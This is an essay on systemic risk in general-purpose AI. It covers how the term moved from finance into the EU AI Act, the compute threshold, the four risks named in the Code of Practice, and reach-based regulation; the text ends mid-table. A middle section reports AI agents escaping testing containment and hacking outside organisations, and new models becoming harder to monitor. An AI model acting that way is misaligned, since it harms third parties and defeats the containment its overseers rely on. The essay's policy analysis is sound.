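# Systemic risk in general-purpose AI: scale, severity, reversibility and the attribution of harm

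## What separates a systemic risk from a local one

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. The same model may answer medical questions in a chatbot, draft letters for a bank and write code for a power company. Systemic risk is the risk that such a model harms a whole society, economy or sector, and not only the people using it. Researchers and lawmakers roughly agree on that much, but they dispute what else "systemic" requires. The answer affects which companies the law regulates most heavily. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) explains that, under the European Union's AI Act, only companies whose general-purpose models are classified as posing systemic risk have to meet the law's substantial risk-management duties.

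Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells one user that two medicines are safe to take together. The user may be badly hurt, but the harm is local because it is limited to that person and perhaps their family, and it doesn't make anyone else more likely to come to harm. Now suppose the company behind the chatbot releases an update overnight, and from the next morning the model gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. Thousands of people can now act on it on the same day, and pharmacists and emergency departments have to deal with all of them at once. Definitions of systemic risk differ on whether this is a systemic harm or just a large number of local ones.

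### From provider to user

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. Some of those parts are for safety, such as a filter that blocks harmful questions or answers. A company can also build a customer-service chatbot on another company's model.

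A value chain runs from the model to the person using it. The provider develops the model and puts it on the market. Product makers add their own instructions, data and filters, and deployers, such as hospitals or banks, use the products in their own work. A fault can enter at any point in this chain. Every product built on a model may inherit the model's faults, unless a later filter catches them. If a hospital sets up its own tool badly, the effects are probably confined to that hospital. The point of entry limits how far a fault can spread, but it is a poor guide to how much damage the fault will do.

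The AI Act defines risk as a combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and risk researchers used much the same formula long before. The formula does not distinguish failures that happen separately from failures that happen together. Suppose a thousand clinics each run their own software for sorting patients by urgency, and each program has a one per cent chance of failing in a given year. On average, ten clinics lose their software each year, and their patients go to a nearby clinic. If all thousand clinics used one model with the same chance of failure, the average would still be ten clinics a year (1,000 × 0.01). But in most years no clinic would fail, and about once a century they would all fail together, leaving patients with no working clinic nearby.

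If severity just means the number of clinics that fail, both arrangements get the same score, but hardly anyone would call them equally safe. Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, accept "probability times damage" as a good measure of ordinary, well-understood risks, but think it leaves out too much when the risks are systemic.

### How the word left finance

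Economists studying banking met the problem first. *What Is Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) defines systemic risk as the risk of a breakdown in an entire system, as opposed to its individual parts, and later writers quote this definition most often. The evidence for such a breakdown is that most or all of the parts move together. In banking, failures cluster in one country or across several, and in securities markets, many prices fall at the same time. Kaufman and Scott also complained that people used the term to mean different things. They found three concepts in the existing literature, which differ over whether the damage comes from one big shock, a chain of failures or a shared exposure.

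*Notes from the Vault*, a commentary series from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, rates their definition as probably the best so far but finds the word "breakdown" vague. For example, it is unclear whether the run on Northern Rock, a British bank, during the crisis of 2007–2008 was a sign that the financial system might break down or just one bank in trouble. Clustering is easier to observe, since anyone with the records can count failed banks, but AI has no agreed list of parts to count.

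In the same year, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) extended the term well beyond banks. Its study *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* (2003) applies the term to any risk that affects the systems society depends on, such as health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. The study covers natural disasters, industrial accidents, infectious diseases, terrorism and food safety, but mostly leaves out financial markets, so the term now had a second meaning largely separate from finance. The OECD's definition is also easier to meet, because it includes risks that affect a system without breaking it, as a bad flu season does to the health system every few years.

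A wider term also makes it necessary to specify which system is at risk. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) argues that a systemic risk always belongs to a particular domain, because a banking collapse and a pandemic spread through quite different structures. An event then counts as systemic if it affects all or a large part of that domain, even if it isn't very probable. On this reading, the faulty medical update could be systemic for a country's emergency care but trivial for its economy.

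Ortwin Renn, a German sociologist of risk, did much to give the wider meaning some content. With Klinke he named four properties of systemic risks:

- Complexity: it is hard to identify and measure the links between many possible causes and a particular harm, often because of feedback or long delays.
- Uncertainty: measurement error, chance or plain ignorance weakens confidence in whatever links people do find.
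- Ambiguity: people accept the same data and still reasonably disagree about what it means. Most analysts think pesticide residues in food pose a very low health risk, for instance, and many people want strict rules anyway.
- Ripple effects: the harm has second- and third-round consequences far from where it began.

In *Systemic Risks* (2016), Renn uses mad cow disease in Britain to show how harm ripples outward. The disease hurt farmers, then the animal feed industry, the national economy, public health procedures and politics. People refused to eat British beef even though the evidence pointed to little danger.

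Complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity depend at least partly on how well people understand a risk, while ripple effects are about what the harm does. If the list is taken literally, a risk could become less systemic because scientists had studied it more, which seems odd if it could still bring down a health service. Renn's own list has also changed. The 2016 article describes systemic risks as global, interconnected, nonlinear (a small cause can have a very large effect) and stochastic (chance plays a big part in the outcome).

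In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) traces the term "systemic risk" from banking through the OECD and Renn into the AI Act, and argues that its meaning changed along the way. In finance, the danger comes from inside a network of institutions that owe each other money, whereas much of the danger from general-purpose AI comes from how a model interacts with society. Carey objects that lawmakers ended up using "systemic risk" as a stand-in for not knowing what these models will do.

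### How AI researchers use it now

The term "systemic risk" now covers many kinds of harm. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) identified 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of it. They drew these from 86 documents, selected from 1,781 found in three academic databases by removing duplicates and screening the rest. The categories include loss of control over AI, discrimination, damage to democracy, environmental harm, concentration of power, warfare and harm to animals. The sources include energy use, job automation, dependence on a few providers and the difficulty of working out who is responsible. The researchers followed the AI Act's definition, which they read as covering large-scale threats to societies or economies, and noted that finance uses the term differently.

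The search terms also included "catastrophic", "existential", "structural" and "societal" risks, so a paper could be included without ever calling anything systemic. This explains some of the review's breadth. The categories also rest on a rapid first reading, and Uuk and colleagues did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible. One of the 13 categories, "irreversible change", overlaps with democracy and warfare, since a war or the end of a democracy can be irreversible too. Still, the review is decent evidence that academics worry about many kinds of society-wide harm from AI, and that "systemic risk" has become a convenient name for all of them.

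Other writers define systemic risk much more narrowly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the term only for harms that arise from interactions between AI systems and society, including cases where every system works as its designers intended. By that definition the faulty medical update isn't systemic, because it is a failure of one model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* seems to use the term in a similar way. According to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy (*International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*), the report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and a wrong answer about medicines looks like a malfunction however many people receive it. Hacker and colleagues, by contrast, count the failure of a single widely adopted model as one of four levels at which systemic risk can appear, so the update could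 count as systemic under their definition.

### Many, grave, spreading, lasting

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for four different properties of a harm: how many people it reaches, how grave it is for them, whether it spreads, and whether it lasts. Klinke and Renn already kept most of these apart, scoring the extent of damage separately from its geographic spread, duration and reversibility.

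Risk researchers don't classify a risk as systemic just because it harms many people. The OECD study uses car accidents as its example of a risk with only an isolated impact on society. The International Risk Governance Center's *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* (2018) groups car accidents and obesity with bicycle theft as "conventional" risks, because they are familiar and there are well-tested ways to manage them. Its systemic group includes pandemics, the 2008 financial crisis and climate change. This classification is a choice about terminology, and a risk that kills people one at a time, year after year, may well deserve more money and attention than one that could take down a payments network for a week.

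A severe harm can also remain local. ChatGPT falsely connected a Norwegian man with the murder of children, and Hacker and colleagues treat this as a serious wrong to him that may not be systemic if such cases stay exceptional. They think AI falsehoods in general can become systemic once there are so many that people stop trusting their sources of information, including evidence in court. Most of those falsehoods could be quite minor individually.

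Finance cared most about spread, which is easy to confuse with size. When Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The federal deposit insurer protected every creditor, so no bank lost anything, but congressional staff estimated what would have happened without that protection. Kaufman and Scott report that even a loss of sixty cents on the dollar would have made only 27 of those banks insolvent. At ten cents, more than twice Continental's actual loss, none would have failed. The damage would not have spread because the other banks had kept their exposure small relative to their capital.

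The same caution applies to AI, where it is easy to confuse the spread of a fault with the spread of harm. A fault spreads when it passes from a model into the products built on it, while harm spreads when one person's injury makes another person's more likely. The medical update spreads a fault to every user within a day, but its harm starts to spread only when, for example, emergency departments fill up and a heart patient who has never used a chatbot has to wait too long.

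How long a harm lasts is a separate question. *Defining Systemic Risk* (Hendricks, 2009) proposes two definitions, one of which includes duration. It describes a shift from one stable state to a much worse one, which feedback then makes hard to reverse. The Aral Sea in Central Asia is a good example. It began shrinking in the 1960s after irrigation projects diverted the rivers that fed it, and by 2007 it was a tenth of its original size. According to the IRGC, its ecosystem could not return to its original state even after the cause was gone. Harm from software can also be irreversible, even though a provider can withdraw a bad update within hours. Withdrawing the update repairs the model but does not help a patient whose kidneys have already failed.

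### Five views, and a further question

People who write about systemic risk from general-purpose AI emphasize different sources of it. Some expect society-wide danger mainly from rare abilities of the most advanced models, such as giving serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Others focus on how many people use a model directly, since a modest fault becomes a public problem when it affects hundreds of millions of people. A third group worries that many institutions will fail together because they rely on the same model, or on models that make the same mistakes. Others argue that small harms can accumulate until they change how a society works, even without a dramatic failure. Some critics think the risk lies in what particular institutions do with a model rather than in the model itself.

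Whichever view is right, someone still has to work out who caused a given harm, and deciding that the harm was systemic may make this harder. The IRGC describes systemic risks as involving distributed responsibility, in which everyone answers for a part of the system and nobody has the authority to act on all of it. If public trust in written evidence fell over ten years, dozens of models and millions of users would have contributed, and no one could identify a single model as the cause. The faulty medical update would be easier to trace, because its provider would have a release date, a version number and probably a record of who got the wrong answer, but experts would still disagree about whether the harm was systemic.

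## The view that systemic risk comes from what the most advanced models can do

European law mostly takes this view. *Recital 111* of the European Union's AI Act, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, starts from the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". A capability is something a model can do when a person or another program gives it a task. People who hold this view worry that a single user could cause a disaster for everyone else with abilities that only a few models have.

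### The definition, clause by clause

Under the definition in Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk must first be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On an ordinary reading of "specific", this excludes dangers that weaker models pose just as much. The faulty medical update would therefore probably fail this condition, because a small, outdated model can also give a wrong answer about two medicines.

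The risk must also have a "significant impact on the Union market". The Act treats even an epidemic as a market impact because it grew out of EU product-safety law, which governs what companies may sell. The impact can come from a model's reach, meaning how many people use it, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model with very few users can therefore qualify because of the damage it might do, and regulators don't have to wait for that damage to happen.

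Finally, the harm must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". Faults spread when products inherit them, whereas a dangerous ability spreads because each new product built on the model may give more people access to it, unless the product maker blocks the ability.

Recital 111 supports the capability view slightly less clearly than the article does. Under the recital, a model presents systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if its reach gives it a significant impact on the market. Reach therefore seems to be sufficient on its own, whereas under the article it only helps a risk from capabilities to qualify. Courts use recitals to interpret an article, but a recital can't override it, so the text still favours the capability view.

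### How a model enters the class

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission designates it. Because such evaluations are hard to agree on, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication).

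The figure is a total number of operations, although Carey describes it as a number of operations per second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to reach it. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need less than twelve days. The total covers a model's initial training on large amounts of data, its later fine-tuning, and the generation of any artificial training data. A provider can estimate the total before training ends, and so before anyone can fully test the model.

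A provider whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission without delay. It may then argue that the model's characteristics make it safe despite passing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the factors it should consider, including the size of the model and its training data, the kinds of input and output it handles, its autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of its users. Carey objects that the annex gives no guidance on how to weigh these factors against one another.

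Few people defend the 10^25 figure as it stands. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code of Practice, also supported a revision. Carey put the number of models above the threshold in 2025 at around twenty-five. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

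The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July, did not change the definition, the threshold or Annex XIII. It also kept the Commission's power to change the threshold through a delegated act, a secondary rule that the European Parliament or the Council can block. They normally have three months to object, so even a change adopted in the autumn of 2026 would probably not be in force by December 2026. The threshold therefore still appears to be 10^25.

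### Nine characteristics and four named risks

The Act says which models are in the class but doesn't name the disasters it has in mind. The Code of Practice does. In the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) specify four risks that every provider signing the chapter must treat as systemic:

- Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
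- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, meaning help with large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on power or water supplies.
- Harmful manipulation, where a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

A provider must look for further risks and judge whether they are systemic. The Code lists three essential characteristics of systemic risk, taken from Article 3(65), and six contributing ones, which strengthen the case that a risk is systemic. The table applies all nine to cyber offence, using the example of a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working programs to exploit them.

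| Characteristic | What it means | Does cyber offence fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Essential: capability | The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities | Yes, as long as only the strongest models can do this |
| Essential: market impact | The risk has a significant impact on the EU market | Yes. An attack on payment or power companies could disrupt several countries |
| Essential: propagation | The impact can spread at scale across the value chain | Partly. Products can spread access to the ability, but the victims may use none of them |
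| Contributing: capability | The risk grows with capability or appears at the frontier | Yes. A better model finds more flaws and needs less help from its user |
| Contributing: reach | The risk grows with the number of people a model reaches | Weakly. One skilled attacker may be enough |
| Contributing: velocity | Harm can arrive faster than people can respond | Yes. Attackers can reuse a program in minutes, while repairs may take weeks |
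| Contributing: cascading | The risk can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions | Yes. A power cut can stop trains and close operating theatres |
| Contributing: reversal | The harm is difficult or impossible to undo | Mixed. Backups restore files, but nobody can make stolen medical records secret again |
| Contributing: asymmetry | A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm | Yes. A small group could disrupt services for millions |

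Cyber offence meets the criteria fairly comfortably, as expected, since the drafters had already listed it. The propagation clause fits less well. It suits a defect that spreads from a model into products and on to customers. In a cyberattack, the harm starts with one user and spreads through the victims' networks, which are outside the AI value chain. The clause fits only if it also covers the spread of access to the ability to carry out attacks.

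The capability entry could also change over time. Once anyone can download a cheap model that finds the same flaws, the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models, and more attackers will probably have the ability. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws first. Whether a stronger model makes software less safe overall depends on who gets to use it first and how quickly the people running the software install repairs.

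### The case for looking at capabilities

If a model can guide a moderately trained biologist through making a dangerous virus, one person could use it to start an epidemic, even if a hundred million others use it harmlessly for homework. A regulator would learn almost nothing about that danger by studying the average user. Risks like this depend on the worst thing that someone can do with the model and how many people it takes. Having more users makes it more likely that one of them is an attacker, but a handful of users may be enough for the harm to occur.

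A model can also cause harm before it has any customers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations in the summer of 2026. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running programs. OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

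These incidents support the view in an important respect, because the models harmed outsiders while their developers were testing them, and a regulator who only counted users would have had no reason to look. They are much weaker evidence of danger to a whole society, since they involved only four organisations and nothing in Stanciuc's account suggests that the harm spread further. They do show that a model can be capable of breaking into outside systems while its provider fails to contain it. If a model could do the same to a power grid, the argument for waiting until it had a million users would look very weak.

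The remaining, practical argument is that the provider is usually the only company in the value chain that can test the model thoroughly, retrain it, limit access to it or decide not to release it. A hospital that builds a tool on somebody else's model can filter the tool's answers, but it can't remove information about viruses from the model. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition of the text, reproduces the commitments that follow from this. Before putting a model on the market, a provider must assess systemic risks and send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the risks are unacceptable, the provider must not proceed without addressing them.

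Acting early matters most for models that anyone can download, because a provider can't retrieve every copy once it has published the model's parameters (the numbers the model learned in training). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the safety chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects the strongest developers to test and secure their models.

All of this works only if testing finds the dangerous abilities. According to Recital 111 of the Act, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after its release or once deployers interact with it. An agent with new tools, or a user with a clever technique, may get results that the provider's testers never saw. Early testing is still useful, but a model can pass it and have dangerous abilities that the testers missed.

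### Carey's objections

Carey agrees that general-purpose AI needs regulation but disputes the category of "systemic risk." In his account, a company learns from the term that its model is dangerous, but not what the danger is. The definition of high-impact capabilities makes this worse because it refers only to what the most advanced models can do, without explaining why those abilities would hurt anyone.

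He also thinks the compute threshold is a poor guide. A model trained below 10^25 operations could be very dangerous if a company built it into critical infrastructure, while a larger one might pose no systemic risk. Developers can also improve a model's results by using more computation when it answers, which training totals don't capture. These are good objections to treating 10^25 as a measure of danger, but they are weaker against using it as a presumption, because the Commission can designate a smaller model and the provider of a larger one can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The weakness of this arrangement is that someone has to notice the smaller model before the Commission can designate it.

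Carey uses an example from fisheries to show how law can turn uncertain science into fixed rules. The EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape and stocks would recover. Scientists later questioned the policy because removing the larger fish left a stock less likely to produce large fish. Carey sees AI regulators as being in a similar position, with even less settled science to start from.

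But the example also supports the other side, because the mesh rule depended on a specific scientific belief and a looser rule would have been easier to correct. The history of the AI Act suggests the same lesson. ChatGPT appeared after the Commission had proposed the law, and lawmakers had to add general-purpose models during the negotiations because these models didn't fit the original categories. A fixed list of dangers from that period would have several gaps by now. When nobody knows which abilities the next model will have, a category that regulators can fill in later seems better than a precise but mistaken one.

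Carey rightly insists that flexibility has drawbacks. Companies can't plan well around a category whose contents may change, and citizens can't easily tell whether the law protects them from a particular harm. Somebody also has to decide which risks belong in the category, and Carey fears that this will be the providers, since they have most of the expertise and took part in drafting the Code. They would favour risks they can measure, and he points to a draft that moved fundamental rights onto a list of risks for "potential consideration".

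He is partly right about this. He was writing before the Code was final, and more than a thousand interested parties took part in the process. The European Commission describes the Code as the work of independent experts. The finished text requires providers to address the four specified risks but gives them more freedom over how much risk to accept. A company can't ignore cyber offence, for example, but it makes the first decision about how much hacking capability is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers write their own acceptance criteria, with measurable tiers of risk, at least one tier that none of their models has yet reached, and a margin for error.

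Carey's last objection is that the Act puts its systemic-risk duties on the provider of the model. The systems built on that model are subject only to some transparency duties, unless they fall into one of the Act's separate high-risk categories. Yet people are harmed through systems, because a model does nothing until somebody builds it into one.

The July 2026 amendments close part of this gap. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the AI Office now supervises most systems that a provider builds on its own model, and its officials may enter the provider's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The same office can therefore examine both a model and the chatbot its provider makes from it. But the amendments add no duty to assess systemic risk in the system as a whole. They also leave out systems that one company builds on another's model, except those inside very large online platforms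 and search engines. Safety systems in critical infrastructure also remain outside the AI Office's exclusive remit, although infrastructure is where Carey expects a modest model to become dangerous.

### A frontier that moves

A model can leave the class without changing. Suppose a model released in 2024 could help a competent hacker break into a water company, which put it level with the best models of its day, and that by late 2026 newer models can do far more. On the wording of the Act, the old model no longer has high-impact capabilities because it no longer matches the most advanced models. It can still help the hacker, and the water company may still be running the same software.

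This result is defensible if the hacker can just as easily use a newer and stronger model, because the old one then adds little to the danger. The Code takes a similar approach to theft. According to Zacherl, the Code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain nothing new. But if providers guard their newest models closely and leave older ones with weak safeguards, an attacker may well prefer an older one.

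In practice, a model doesn't leave the class automatically, because its training total never shrinks. The presumption applies until the provider successfully contests it or the Commission raises the threshold. If the Commission keeps the threshold at 10^25, the class will fill up with models that are no longer near the frontier, but raising it to keep the class small will remove models whose capabilities haven't changed. The burden on French and German firms may be a fair reason for a higher threshold, but it has no bearing on whether the removed models are safe.

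A threshold based on particular abilities would make more sense for the dangers central to this view. A model that can break into a water company's computer systems would then remain in the class until water companies improved their defences, however far other models had advanced. Recital 111 already provides for benchmarks and indicators of capability to supplement the compute figure. Agreeing on those benchmarks is harder than counting operations, which is presumably why the Act started with a compute threshold.

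### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. It first used these powers to ask leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The questions soon turned to the escaped agents, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported on 14 October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the Office asked both companies about every case in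 which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission sought more detail in November, including on reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter also covers an open letter from three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories want the Commission to go beyond requests if necessary, up to imposing fines and removing models from the market. They also complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results. This problem affects the threshold directly, since outsiders can't easily verify how much computation a company used.

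On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers, as Stanciuc reported two days later. Some press reports had described the companies as under investigation since October, but by the Commission's account it had not begun formal proceedings.

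If they do begin, the companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply. It exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, and legal experts questioned in October whether the law covers that stage. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Much may depend on whether the models involved were already on the market.

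Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has said that the existing rules are perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). That position will be hard to defend if the exemption covers these incidents, because the Commission could not enforce the duties meant to make a model safe until the model reached the market.

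## The view that systemic risk comes from how many people a model reaches

On the capability view, a model can threaten a whole society before it has any customers. Other researchers worry more about what happens once a fairly ordinary model has become part of daily life for millions of people. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) make this case in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They define a model's reach as the number of people who directly interact with it, and argue that regulators could use reach as one factor in deciding which models pose systemic risk.

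### Small biases and large audiences

Many people now get information from chatbots, so how a chatbot tends to answer affects what they learn about a subject and what they never hear. One slanted answer will rarely change anyone's mind, but a popular model may give the same slanted answer millions of times. Röttger and colleagues argue that the small effects of these answers add up to a shift in what a society believes.

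The examples given for this view are fairly mundane. A model might argue against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, or fall back on gender stereotypes when it writes stories. It might treat American customs as normal everywhere, which could make cultures more alike and serve people from other cultures less well. It might also mislead people about climate change. Even an old or mediocre model can do all of this without being misused. A filter that blocks dangerous requests wouldn't prevent these harms, because they can come from ordinary requests, such as asking for a short story.

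Röttger and colleagues concede that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes, so its harms are probably less severe than those of the most capable models. But they think its harms are much more certain. They write that because so many people already use these models, risks from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now".

The concession is easy to accept, but the second claim goes beyond the evidence. Many people use these models, and it would be surprising if the models had no biases. But the argument also requires the biases to change people's beliefs by enough to matter and mostly in the same direction. Röttger and colleagues illustrate this step with examples but don't measure it. If one popular model leans left and another leans right, some of the effect will cancel out.

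They also need a reason to call the result systemic, because risk researchers don't count car accidents as systemic, however many people die in them. The reason is presumably that beliefs affect things a whole society shares, such as elections and public debate.

### The prevention paradox

The general form of the argument comes from medicine. In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that many people at a small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at a high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. The risk was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 and 13.1 per 1,000 for mothers aged 40 to 44. But the mothers under 30 had 78 per cent of all the babies and therefore 51 per cent of the cases, while mothers aged 40 and over had only 13 per cent of the cases.

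A cause can therefore matter a great deal to a population and still explain little about any one member. In a study of British civil servants that Marmot describes in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7 per cent of the individual variation in lung cancer deaths, because most smokers don't die of lung cancer. Yet 95 per cent of those deaths were among smokers. Similarly, chatbots might explain almost nothing about why one voter disagrees with another, even if they had shifted the whole electorate's views.

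As a result, a measure that does a lot of good for a population may offer little to each person who takes part, which Rose called the "prevention paradox". Most drivers, for example, would have been fine without a seat belt. Later writers also use the term for the fact that a large group at low risk can account for more harm than a small group at high risk. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* applies it to alcohol, where moderate drinkers account for most of the harm because there are so many of them. If the paradox holds for chatbots, few users will ask a provider to remove a slight bias, because they will hardly notice the difference.

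The comparison works better for some harms than for others. Rose was adding up small chances of a serious disease, and a heart attack is just as bad for someone whose risk was low. A slightly changed opinion is a small effect rather than a small chance of a large one. A million slightly changed opinions matter mainly when something combines them, as a vote does. Rose's reasoning fits better when a chatbot occasionally gives a suicidal person a terrible answer, because each case can be fatal.

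Rose also warned that when everyone receives a treatment, even a rare side effect can outweigh the benefit. *Combating Disease Mongering* argues that his followers have forgotten this warning. Rose cited a trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one patient in a thousand each year. An update to a popular model has the same problem. If a provider made its chatbot too cautious to discuss medicines at all, millions of people would lose useful answers along with the bad ones.

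### The precedent in the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act already regulates companies according to their reach. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Regulators don't have to show first that a service is dangerous. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) gives the reason for this approach as the greater potential of services with the widest reach to affect their users.

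ChatGPT came under these rules on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated it a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must then assess and reduce systemic risks to minors, mental and physical well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security, as well as the spread of illegal content. Several of these risks are close to the ones Röttger and colleagues have in mind.

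The designation may not cover all of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI reported 159.1 million EU users for ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold. But many conversations never involve a web search, and it is unclear whether the law covers those. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Even if it doesn't, they expect the assessment to examine how the model selects, ranks and cites its sources.

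They also point out that approved outside researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI. This access matters when the harm consists of slight biases, because no single user can see a pattern that appears only across thousands of conversations.

The law requires the Board to report on systemic risks every year, but *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first report for mostly summarising what companies, academics and civil-society groups had already published. The Board also declined to assess whether the platforms were meeting their obligations. A user threshold makes the largest services easy to identify, but regulators can identify them and still learn very little about the harm.

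### How to count a model's users

The Digital Services Act counts the users of a service, but the AI Act classifies models, whose users are harder to count. Röttger and colleagues reject surveys because people who use ChatGPT often don't know which model or version they are using. They also reject public data such as downloads, news coverage and search traffic, which measure a model's popularity but not how many Europeans use it in a given month.

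The companies that give people access to a model do have that information. Röttger and colleagues call all of them providers, including those that only host a model another company developed. Each host would report three monthly figures for each model:

- The number of registered users who sent it more than a set number of requests through an app or website.
- The number of separate internet addresses that did so, where a service doesn't require registration. This is less accurate, since one person may use several addresses.
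- The number of customers who did so through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another company's model.

They don't set the minimum number of requests, but it should be more than one, so that people who try a model once don't count, and low enough to include casual users. The regulator would then add up the figures from all hosts and compare the total with a threshold, which they think should probably be in the millions. They expect hundreds of hosts to have thousands of users or more, and only these would have to report.

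Users are undercounted mainly because many of them reach a model through other companies' software. Suppose a travel company with two million customers builds an assistant on another company's model. The model's host sees requests from one API customer and counts one user. Röttger and colleagues solve this by requiring the travel company to report its two million users. This would count people twice if they use the model through two products. Röttger and colleagues expect the double counting to be negligible, which seems optimistic for a model that is built into a chatbot, an office program and a phone.

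They leave out indirect exposure, such as reading an article that a model wrote or having a spam filter sort one's email. If they included it, practically every internet user would count as reached by every major model, and the measure would no longer distinguish between models. That is a good reason for a regulator to exclude it, but the exclusion is hard to reconcile with their argument. If five journalists use a biased model to write for a million readers, the model has five users by this count, although its bias may affect what a million people read.

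The count can also be misleadingly high because it includes everyone who used a model, whatever they discussed. A model's political bias, for example, can have little effect on someone who only asks it for recipes. The proposal also counts each version separately, so a provider could keep every version below the threshold by spreading its customers over several.

Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, the Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption is narrower than the one based on training compute, because it concerns only market impact and the Commission would still have to decide whether to designate the model.

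The number of business users is also a poor guide to how many people a model affects. A model used by ten thousand self-employed translators would meet the test, but one used by twenty large banks with fifty million customers between them would not. Under the annex, the Commission must also consider the number of registered end-users, but there is no threshold for that number.

### From 0.07 per cent to half a million people

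OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. By September 2026, the number had passed one billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The last column of the table applies the 2025 rates to this larger number, although the rates may have changed since.

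| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
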